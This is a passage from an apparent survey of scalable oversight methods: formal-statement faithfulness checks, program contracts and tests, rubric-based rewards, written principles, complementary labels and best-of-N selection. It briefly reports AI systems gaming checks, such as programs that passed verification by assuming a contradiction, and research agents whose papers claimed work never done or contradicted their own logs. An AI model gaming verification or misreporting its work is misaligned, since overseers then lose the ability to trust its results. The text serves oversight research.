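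Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to make comparing a formal statement with its informal original more mechanical. A language model reads the informal statement and lists claims that should imply it or follow from it. Lean then tests whether the same implications hold for the formal statement. On their own benchmark, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of unfaithful statements, and checking only that the code compiled caught 41.2%.

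Their definition counts a formal statement as faithful if it can be proved equivalent to the accepted formalisations in Lean's theory. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each is provable without the other, so even the trivial version of the extreme value theorem counts as faithful. The method can still detect this version in practice, because each test runs for at most 30 seconds and usually finds only easy connections. Its success therefore depends partly on the prover's limits, and a stronger prover could make it worse at detecting trivial versions of known theorems. The definition is more informative for an open problem, because nobody can yet prove the intended statement.

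Expert readers make mistakes too. One textbook exercise in the study by Feng, Mao and colleagues concerns vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, a convention that the book sets earlier and the exercise does not repeat. The Lean version published in ProofNet, an expert-curated collection, covered only the complex numbers. A second group of experts found the error when they reviewed the collection, and they corrected the statement.

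## Contracts and tests for programs the overseer could not write

Programmers also write formal statements of what software should do, and a program can often check whether the software meets them. In principle, the person who writes such a statement doesn't need to know how to write the software.

### Too weak and too strong

A contract for a program has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. For a program that sorts a list, the precondition might be that every entry is a number, so the contract does not cover a list of names. A first attempt at the postcondition is that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.

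A program that returns the empty list for every input meets this contract, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The contract also needs a clause requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With both clauses, the only acceptable output for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3.

Now suppose the author instead requires each number to be larger than the one before it. Together with the second clause, this makes it impossible to sort 3, 1, 3, so the contract rejects every correct program. A subtler case is a contract for sorting customer records by city that also requires customers from the same city to stay in their original order. Some fast sorting methods do not preserve that order, so if the user doesn't care about it, the contract rejects good programs.

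A contract is too weak if it accepts programs that its author would not want, and too strong if it rejects programs that its author would want. Both are failures of faithfulness, and a contract can fail in both ways. For a sorting program, the rule "each number must be larger than the one before it", on its own, accepts an empty list as output and rejects 1, 3, 3. Preconditions have the reverse effect, because one that restricts the input too much makes the contract too weak. If the input list may have at most one entry, a program that returns it unchanged counts as a correct sorting program.

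### How much easier is the contract than the program?

The sorting contract is much easier to write than a good sorting program, because its two clauses fit in a sentence and don't specify a method. The advantage is smaller when a program consists mainly of specific rules. A contract for payroll software, for example, has to include the same tax bands, exemptions and rounding rules as the code.

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages memory and controls how other programs communicate. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C code, verified by more than 150,000 lines of proof script. The abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does but not how, takes about 4,900 lines. The specification is thus roughly half as long as the code, and the proof is at least 17 times as long, though lines in different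 languages are not strictly comparable.

A computer checks the proof, but a person has to read the specification, which is as long as a substantial program. The team that specified the seL4 kernel could also build it, so the project does not show that people who cannot write a kernel can specify one.

### From a request to a contract

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes using AI to translate ordinary-language requests for software into specifications that a program can check, from single tests to full contracts. His first example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might expect [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might want the repeated number removed entirely, giving [1, 3, 4].

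Lahiri gives a postcondition for the second reading. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. This rules out the first reading but still accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, because 1 occurs once in the input and the contract does not limit how often it occurs in the result. An expert wrote this contract for a trivial task, and it still allows duplicates in the result.

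A system called TiCoder asks the user for much less. It generates several candidate programs from the request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right for one of those inputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has settled that the result should list each shared number once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with this help.

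With TiCoder, the user judges small cases one at a time instead of writing a contract. This suits an overseer who could not write the program but knows what it should do with a small input, such as a short list. The study did not test such overseers, because its participants were professionals working on benchmark problems. If all the candidate programs reflect the same misreading of the request, their outputs match and the user never gets a question about it.

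### Audits of verified programs

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming exercises, each with an English description and a human-written contract in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all of them and examined the contracts that the agents called faulty. They concluded that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. The exercises are elementary, so the contract writers probably made these mistakes despite being able to solve them.

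Of the 80 contracts, 48 contain slips in the use of Lean. The two most common slips push the contract in opposite directions:

| Slip | What the author means | What the contract says | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if" (15 problems) | If the list is not empty, the result is its largest number. | The list is not empty, and the result is its largest number. | Too strong: no program can satisfy it for an empty list. |
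| Missing brackets (12 problems) | The output has the right length, and if there is an entry at position i, it is correct. | If the output has the right length and there is an entry at position i, it is correct. | Too weak: any output of the wrong length passes. |

The statements in the table are simplified illustrations. In 21 problems, the contract was based on a misreading of the English description. In 13 others, the contract was sound, but the description allowed another reasonable reading. One of these descriptions requires dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but does not specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

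Proving a program correct did not reliably expose these faults. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 34 of the 81 exercises with a faulty contract or supporting definition. These included 13 of the 17 exercises whose fault weakened the contract, but only 21 of the other 64. A successful proof is therefore least informative when the contract is too weak, which is also when a bad program is most likely to pass.

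One exercise shows that a program can be much harder to prove correct than to specify or write. It asks for the Collatz sequence of a number, which is found by halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and repeating until the result is 1. The program takes a few lines, and the contract is no harder to write. But proving that the program always finishes would settle the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem.

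Even a contract without mistakes can leave out something the user wanted. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms with expert-written contracts. After a program passed formal verification, a language model judged whether it used the requested algorithm. Gemini-3 Flash passed verification on 43 problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but the judge accepted only 31 of those programs. GPT-5.3 Codex passed verification on 18 problems in Lean, and the judge rejected half of those programs.

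Some of the rejected programs cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. The verification procedure should not have allowed that assumption. Others met the contract, but with a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy the sorting contract, but for a million numbers merge sort needs about 20 million comparisons and bubble sort can need 500 billion. Whether the contract is too weak therefore depends on how many numbers the user needs to sort. The counts of rejected programs are approximate, because the judge was a language model.

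### Testing without knowing the right answer

Most software has tests instead of a formal contract. A typical test gives an input and the expected output, so it specifies a single case. Whoever writes the test must know the right output, and for many programs nobody does. If a program calculates that the shortest route between two cities in a network of 10,000 roads is 412 km, a person with a map can't easily tell whether that is correct. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem, where "oracle" means a source of right answers.

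Metamorphic testing can find errors without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the program's answers to related questions. Suppose the program gives 412 km for the shortest route from A to C, 180 km from A to B, and 200 km from B to C. By those figures, going through B takes only 380 km, so at least one answer is wrong. If every road is two-way, the distance from C to A should also equal the distance from A to C. Adding a road should never make a shortest route longer. An overseer needs some understanding of distance to state these relations, but does not need to be able to find shortest routes.

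A program that passes may still be wrong. One that treats every road as 1 km long satisfies all three relations, because its answers are correct for a map where every road is that length. The tester could catch this error by also checking that doubling every road's length doubles the answer, but would have to think of that relation first.

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking, which gives a stronger guarantee. A checker receives one input and the program's answer to it, and may run the program on other inputs. The checker must pass any program that is right on every input. If the answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must detect a fault with high probability.

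One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose it answers that two unlabelled railway maps, X and Y, show different networks. The checker tosses a coin, takes X for heads and Y for tails, shuffles the stations at random, and asks the program whether the shuffled map matches X. A correct program will answer yes after heads and no after tails. But if X and Y are the same network, the program can't tell from the shuffled map how the coin landed, so its answer is wrong half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing the error is about one in a million. If the program instead answers that the maps match, the checker uses further questions to work out which station corresponds to which, then compares the maps directly.

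A person can run this checker without a method for comparing networks. But people had to invent both the checker and the random test for matrix products, and each depends on an exact mathematical definition of its task. Most software has no such definition, so its testers need expected outputs or relations that they can state themselves.

### Tests that models write for problems they usually fail

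*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a model can write useful tests for programming problems it often fails. A small model with 7 billion parameters attempted each problem up to 50 times and wrote its own tests. A selection rule then chose one attempt by finding groups of programs that behaved alike and agreed with the tests. For comparison, the researchers also selected attempts using tests supplied by the benchmarks. They judged the final choice with separate hidden tests.

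| Benchmark | Single attempt | Chosen from 50 with the model's tests | Chosen from 50 with the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on all four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, where five out of six single attempts failed. They fell furthest behind the supplied tests on BigCodeBench.

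Galanti and colleagues distinguish three reasons this process can end with a wrong program. The model may never have written a correct one. A correct program and an incorrect one may pass and fail exactly the same tests. Or the tests may distinguish the two, but the selection rule combines the test results badly.

For example, suppose program A sorts numbers correctly, while program B sorts them but also removes repeats. If the only test is that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, both programs pass, and the result gives no basis for choosing between them. A second test, that 2, 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, separates them because only A passes. But if the model also writes two mistaken tests, that 5, 5 becomes 5 and that 4, 4 becomes 4, B passes three of the four tests and A passes two, so a rule that counts passes will choose the wrong program.

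With up to 500 attempts per problem, poor aggregation lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Tests that could not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones lowered it by 5.4 to 18.6 points. On BigCodeBench, many correct and incorrect programs had identical test results, so a better selection rule could not have separated them. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the problems had no correct attempt.

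That last group is the most relevant to an overseer who cannot do the task, but the experiment does not measure the quality of the tests written for it. When every candidate program is wrong, selection fails however good the tests are. The gains come from problems that the model solves occasionally. Researchers would have to apply the model's tests to a stronger model's programs to learn whether it can write good tests for problems it cannot solve.

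### Tests by people who had the solution

Two audits by OpenAI indicate roughly how well tests work when the people who write them can do the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of each problem and changes the code, and the change is accepted if it passes hidden tests. The developers who originally fixed the problem wrote those tests, and three software experts reviewed each problem and its tests before OpenAI included it.

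OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further review of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct program without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

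Both kinds of test are too strong. The developers could do the task, and their finished solution may even have caused the problem, because someone with one working program can easily write its incidental features into a test. An overseer without a solution is less likely to make this mistake.

The sample understates how common weak tests are, because OpenAI examined only problems on which a model often failed, and tests that let bad programs through would mostly affect problems that models appear to solve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in the successor benchmark SWE-bench Pro, found such tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. Engineers who reviewed the tasks separately, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated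 that about 30% of the benchmark was unusable and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers identified tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. It's hard to say which figure is more accurate, but an overseer who relies on AI agents to review tests should not assume that the agents notice weak tests as readily as strong ones.

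### Testing a contract before any program exists

People can test a contract before anyone has written a program to meet it. The simplest method is to check that the contract accepts outputs known to be right and rejects altered ones. Someone who could not write a sorting program can still sort three numbers by hand, and so can supply a test case. For the input [3, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 3], and four altered outputs are [], [1, 2], [1, 2, 4] and [3, 2, 1]. A contract that requires only ordered output rejects just the last of these, a score of 25%. Adding a clause that the output must contain the same numbers as the input raises the score to 100%.

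Lahiri calls a contract sound if it accepts the right outputs and complete if it rejects the altered ones, which is roughly the reverse of how the two words apply to a verifier. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), he tried the method on contracts written by GPT-4 that people had already labelled as strong or weak. One contract labelled strong was for a program that finds the numbers two lists share. It required every number in the result to be in both lists but did not require every shared number to be in the result, so the empty list passed. The reviewers had missed this, and the altered outputs exposed it. The method depends on which alterations the tester tries, and ideally they would resemble the mistakes that programs make.

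Testers can also alter programs instead of outputs. They make small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and measure the fraction of broken versions that the contract rejects. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) used this fraction to measure how complete a contract is and found it reliable when compared with human labels, though on only 20 contracts. The procedure usually starts from a correct program, which an overseer may not have, but a simple program that is too slow for practical use is often enough.

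The two methods can give different results. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a program that picks the odd numbers out of a list. A contract that did not require keeping them in order passed a check with broken programs, but known input-output cases revealed the missing requirement. A likely reason is that small changes to such a program affect which numbers it keeps, but rarely their order.

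Neither method shows that a contract can be met. Zhao and colleagues proved in Lean, for some of their hardest problems, that each clause of the contract was satisfiable and that dropping any clause would admit unwanted results. Checking clauses one at a time can miss a conflict between them. "Each number is larger than the one before" and "the output has the same numbers as the input" are each satisfiable, but they cannot both hold for the input 3, 1, 3. A more convincing proof is a program that meets the whole contract, however slowly. For sorting, the program could try every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. It may need up to 3.6 million tries for ten numbers, but it proves that the contract is satisfiable, and writing it requires no knowledge of sorting methods.

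Two people can also write the contract independently and compare their versions as a check. In the CLEVER audit, comparing contracts exposed most of the faults, whereas trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half. An earlier automatic check, which tested the contracts on many generated cases, had flagged 18 exercises.

The comparison is informative only if the model writing the contract and the model writing the program work independently. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model turned the numerical entry criteria for clinical trials, such as a minimum age, into a contract, while another wrote a program to apply the same criteria. When both worked from the same prepared list of facts, the program met the contract at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, but this showed only that they had copied the same list. When two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each read the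 original text instead, they agreed on 59.3% of the documents. Some of the disagreement came from their instructions, which told one copy to read literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant.

Maji also varied which model was weaker. The contract and program agreed on 53.0% of the documents when the less capable GPT-4.1-nano wrote the contract and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the program. Agreement fell to 14.3% when the models swapped roles, and in one of those cases the program had called the contract's own definition instead of working out the criteria. These results don't establish that a weaker model can write contracts nearly as well as a stronger one, because nobody checked the contracts against a correct reading of the trials. The program also had to match only the criteria that the contract mentioned, so a weak model that overlooks half the criteria produces a contract that is easier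 to match.

Finally, an overseer can list consequences that a good contract should have and ask for proofs of them. Sorting should leave the length of the list unchanged, and sorting a second time should change nothing. Nobody can prove the first from the contract that asks only for ordered output, and the failed attempt points to the missing clause. This method is especially useful when a specification is too long or technical to judge line by line. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel enforces information-flow security, which broadly means that information passes between programs only where the system's rules permit it. A customer who could not follow thousands of lines of specification can understand that property and say whether they want it.

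## Rubrics and written principles for tasks with no formal definition

Most delegated work has no property like "the numbers are in order" that a program can test. It takes judgement to tell whether medical advice, a research plan or a policy analysis is good. To train or test a model on such work, developers often write a rubric and have a second model, the grader, decide which criteria each answer meets.

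### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each question has its own list of k criteria. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

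In their experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, avoiding a common mistake 0.9, an important criterion 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, the grader scored them, and reinforcement learning made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. A fever at that age can be a sign of a serious infection, so the baby needs medical attention straight away. Answer A advises waiting two days. Answer B tells the parent to get help now but leaves out advice on feeding. The rubric's author listed four criteria for grading the answers but forgot a fifth.

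| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs of serious illness | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives advice on feeding | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score on these four** | | 2.3/2.3 = 100% | 1.6/2.3 = 70% |
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| **Score on all five** | | 2.3/3.3 = 70% | 2.6/3.3 = 79% |

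Training on the first four criteria would push the model towards answer A. Adding the fifth, with a weight of 1.0, corrects the ranking. At a weight of 0.7 the two answers would tie, and at 0.3 answer A would win again. Because the scores are summed, points for feeding advice can offset a dangerous omission unless the weights are set to prevent it.

Experts also get rubric weights wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks. Ten gave more of the score to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

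### Who writes the criteria

The best-known rubrics of this kind belong to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote its criteria, about 48,000 according to Gunjal and colleagues. Physicians also judged whether particular answers met particular criteria. They agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1, the model used as grader, agreed with them about as often.

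Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, typically two for each case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The written criteria therefore produced modestly more agreement than chance would.

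Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts was specific to the case. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of it and the physician for 2.4%, so disagreement did not arise mainly because some physicians were stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An overseer may therefore gain more from describing the situation fully than from refining the criteria, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

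Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare rubrics from different authors. They trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, scoring its responses against the physicians' criteria.

| Source of the reward in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
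| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a good answer to work from wrote rubrics that were about as useful for training as the physicians'. Scores were about four points lower when the model wrote the rubrics without one. The same model graded answers in training and in the final test, so some of the gains may reflect that grader's biases.

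Research plans are harder to grade because carrying one out can take months. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their grading criteria from published papers. One model read a paper and wrote down the goal the researchers had faced, a reference solution and 15 things that a valid plan must include. Another model kept the 10 best criteria. The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model, which was also given the criteria, graded the plan. For each criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, and counted the criterion as met only if that part broke none of them.

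Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. The plans' average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts found the trained model's plans sounder, but more often judged the earlier plans clearer and more feasible.

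In these projects, whoever wrote the criteria could mostly do the task or had a finished solution. The physicians could have answered the questions themselves. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reports, required experts to pass a test in their own field before they could write criteria. Goel and colleagues' grader could judge plans better than it could write them partly because another model had given it criteria drawn from the paper.

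Rubrics based on finished solutions can also require details of one particular solution, as OpenAI found that some of its coding tests did. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the goal is to improve AI models' instructions for using software tools, but a criterion requires a trial-and-error method that the goal never mentions. A good plan that used a different method would lose marks.

### Authors with less to go on

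Evidence on rubric writers who lack both expertise and a solution is harder to find. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) comes close to a comparison. Doctoral students wrote rubrics for writing tasks, and general workers wrote them for data visualisation. The researchers compared both sets with rubrics developed through work with an AI agent. The developed rubrics caught about the same share of failures as the students' rubrics on writing tasks, but 17.9% more than the workers' rubrics on visualisation. The researchers suspect that the general workers had less expertise and motivation. But each group worked on a different kind of task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the task.

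They also observe that people who write a rubric from the instructions alone tend to miss details that come up only when someone does the task. Seeing results can help. In an ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts made their criteria more descriptive after they saw a chatbot's answers beside an automatic grader's scores. An overseer who cannot do a task could likewise test a draft rubric on imperfect results from an existing system.

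In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could write rubrics from the instructions alone. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the answer people rejected often looked better, for example because it was longer. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each pair without seeing the answers. Seven models picked the preferred answer 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with the human rubrics.

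One instruction asked for a program that converts every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this was unrealistic and define a workable subset. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and support for literally every query, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to provide that support. The annotators needed to know something about databases to see that the request was unrealistic, but they did not have to write the converter.

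The gap may be smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers had selected pairs that mislead automatic graders. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, AI agents that had researched each task covered 90.9% of the 242 criteria that the software's maintainers considered valid. The maintainers often accepted further criteria they had not thought of. But in *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests advice on pancreatic cancer, average scores were 17.9 points higher with AI-written rubrics than with human-curated ones, though the ranking of the 22 models barely changed. Such a rubric may be good enough for choosing between systems but too lenient for deciding whether to trust any of them.

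### Criteria that the grader has to interpret

A sceptic could say that a rubric only moves the difficulty into its wording. "The experiment must be rigorous" is of little use to a grader that cannot recognise rigour. A grader has to review the whole plan to apply "No overlooked flaws", one of Goel and colleagues' seven guidelines.

Another guideline is that plans should use money and effort efficiently. As training continued, the grader's scores on this guideline rose while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell, even though both were given the same wording. When three leading models graded plans with the human experts' instructions, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

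Human graders also read criteria differently. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), non-experts tended to reward clarity and ease of use, while experts gave more weight to sample size and statistical assumptions. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), an annotator who had not attended the workshops that informed the rubric took one criterion to forbid all embellishment, which the criterion's author had not intended.

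The grader matters much less when the rubric contains the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six inexpensive model configurations answered 24 exam questions and graded each other's work. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the graders explained only 0.2%. But nearly all of this consistency came from the official answer in the rubric, which an overseer who cannot do the task may not have.

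Defenders of rubrics reply that several narrow judgements can be more reliable than one overall verdict. Suppose an answer meets five of ten equally weighted criteria, and the grader has an independent 20% chance of misjudging each one. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the grader's total is within two of the correct total about 96% of the time. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the grader misunderstands "rigorous" and six criteria use the word, all six verdicts may be wrong in the same direction.

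The experimental evidence for the reply is mixed. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, graders had to tell a good medical answer from a deliberately worsened copy. Rubrics helped graders of every size, and the smallest ones most. However, the best training results came from a grader that read all the criteria and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, rather than from the weighted sum. The criteria seem to have helped mainly by guiding an overall judgement.

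*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models ranked school essays, using a scale on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For one essay question, agreement between GPT-4o and the human graders was about 0.4 on overall quality. When GPT-4o had examples and judged qualities such as organisation and word choice separately, agreement on those qualities was between 0.47 and 0.55. The same changes did not help Llama 3.1, which was already at about 0.57 on overall quality.

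Vague wording also explains little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with evaluative language than on factual or procedural ones, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. They tested only 34 criteria, most of them evaluative, so the study could not show much about plainly factual rubrics.

A grader may not follow even clear criteria. In one case from *RubricBench*, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

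The choice of rubric can affect scores more than the grader's inconsistency does. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same model wrote three rubrics for each programming task. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between the three rubrics as between repeated gradings under one of them. An overseer who gets similar scores from regrading with one rubric therefore learns little about whether another reasonable rubric would give the same score.

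*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, lists weighing considerations, judgement and persuasiveness as qualities that criteria fixed in advance may not capture.

### Principles for tasks nobody has foreseen

Writing a rubric for each question requires knowing the questions beforehand. Developers of general-purpose models also write principles meant to apply to any request. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model draft answers, criticise them against a short list of principles and rewrite them. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in training.

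Later documents are longer and give more guidance on handling conflicts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so the company's rules override a developer's, which override a user's.

General principles cover more cases than a rubric but leave more to interpretation. Suppose the owner of a failing business asks a model for help writing a cheerful letter to investors. One principle favours helping users with their projects, and another forbids helping them deceive people. A rule that honesty comes first would settle a direct conflict between the two, but the model would still have to decide whether a cheerful letter is deceptive.

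*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a systematic search for such cases. The researchers generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the models' responses differed substantially. Where they differed strongly, the written specifications tended to have problems, such as principles that contradicted each other or could reasonably be read in more than one way.

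This kind of test suits a weaker overseer because it finds doubtful passages without anyone having to know the right response. But like TiCoder's questions about programs, it cannot reveal a misreading that all the models share.

### Stating only what a result must not be

An overseer who cannot describe a good result may still rule out some bad ones. Ten scientists at US national laboratories did something like this in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and stated the conditions any successful follow-up must meet. An AI agent drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. Some conditions concerned honesty and required no knowledge of the answer, such as the condition that every number in the follow-up paper must match an entry in the experiment's logs.

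Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on honesty, most often because they contradicted the agent's own records or claimed work it had never done. Necessary conditions were enough to reject much bad work on questions nobody had answered. Since no paper passed, the study does not show whether one that met every condition would have been good. The scientists were also experts in their fields, although they had not done these projects.

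*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the same idea to problems that span several specialities. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but confident that it is not a cardiovascular one. Machine learning researchers call such a statement a complementary label, because it identifies a wrong answer instead of the right one.

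The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. The organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that person's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which marks one option as wrong. Because the specialist is chosen at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

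Let A be the AI system's accuracy, and q the share of complementary labels for which it avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it picks that option with probability 1/(K − 1). So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With five options, a system that avoids the rejected option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 80%, and calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the right diagnosis for any of those cases.

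This method requires more labels. To match the precision of n correct answers, the organisers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels. With five options (K = 5) and 80% accuracy (A = 0.8), 475 complementary labels give the same precision as 100 correct answers. With 16 options and 22% accuracy, the organisers would need about 6,500. About one question in K also goes to the specialist who can confirm the answer, and Yin and colleagues combine both kinds of label to get a more precise estimate.

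The method also depends on specialists being right when they rule something out. If 2% of the complementary labels in the five-option example wrongly exclude the correct diagnosis, the estimated accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%. The method is also a weak check on individual answers. If a system is right 80% of the time and a randomly chosen specialist does not rule out its diagnosis, the chance that the diagnosis is correct rises only to about 84%.

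In a test on medical examination questions, 300 complementary labels, each identifying one wrong option, gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full set, but individual estimates varied almost twice as much as those from 300 correct answers. The researchers generated these labels from the answer key, so no specialists took part. They suggest extending the method to debugging, where engineers responsible for different components could each rule out their own as the source of a fault. That works because a fault has a limited number of possible locations, but the list of options for a policy analysis is less clear.

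## What a stronger system does to an incomplete specification

A rubric or a set of tests may sort ordinary results well and still fail on results that a system found by searching for a high score. Developers routinely run such searches when they generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or train a model until its answers score highly. This problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The damage depends on the kind of error in the specification, and in simple cases one can calculate it.

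### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a system writes N reports, a grader scores them, and the user takes the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N selection. Let G be a report's true quality and P its score. Assume that the two are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is also normal with mean 0 and is independent of the score. The user chooses by score alone, so the choice gives no information about Z, which averages zero for the chosen report. The expected quality of that report is therefore ρ times the expected highest score.

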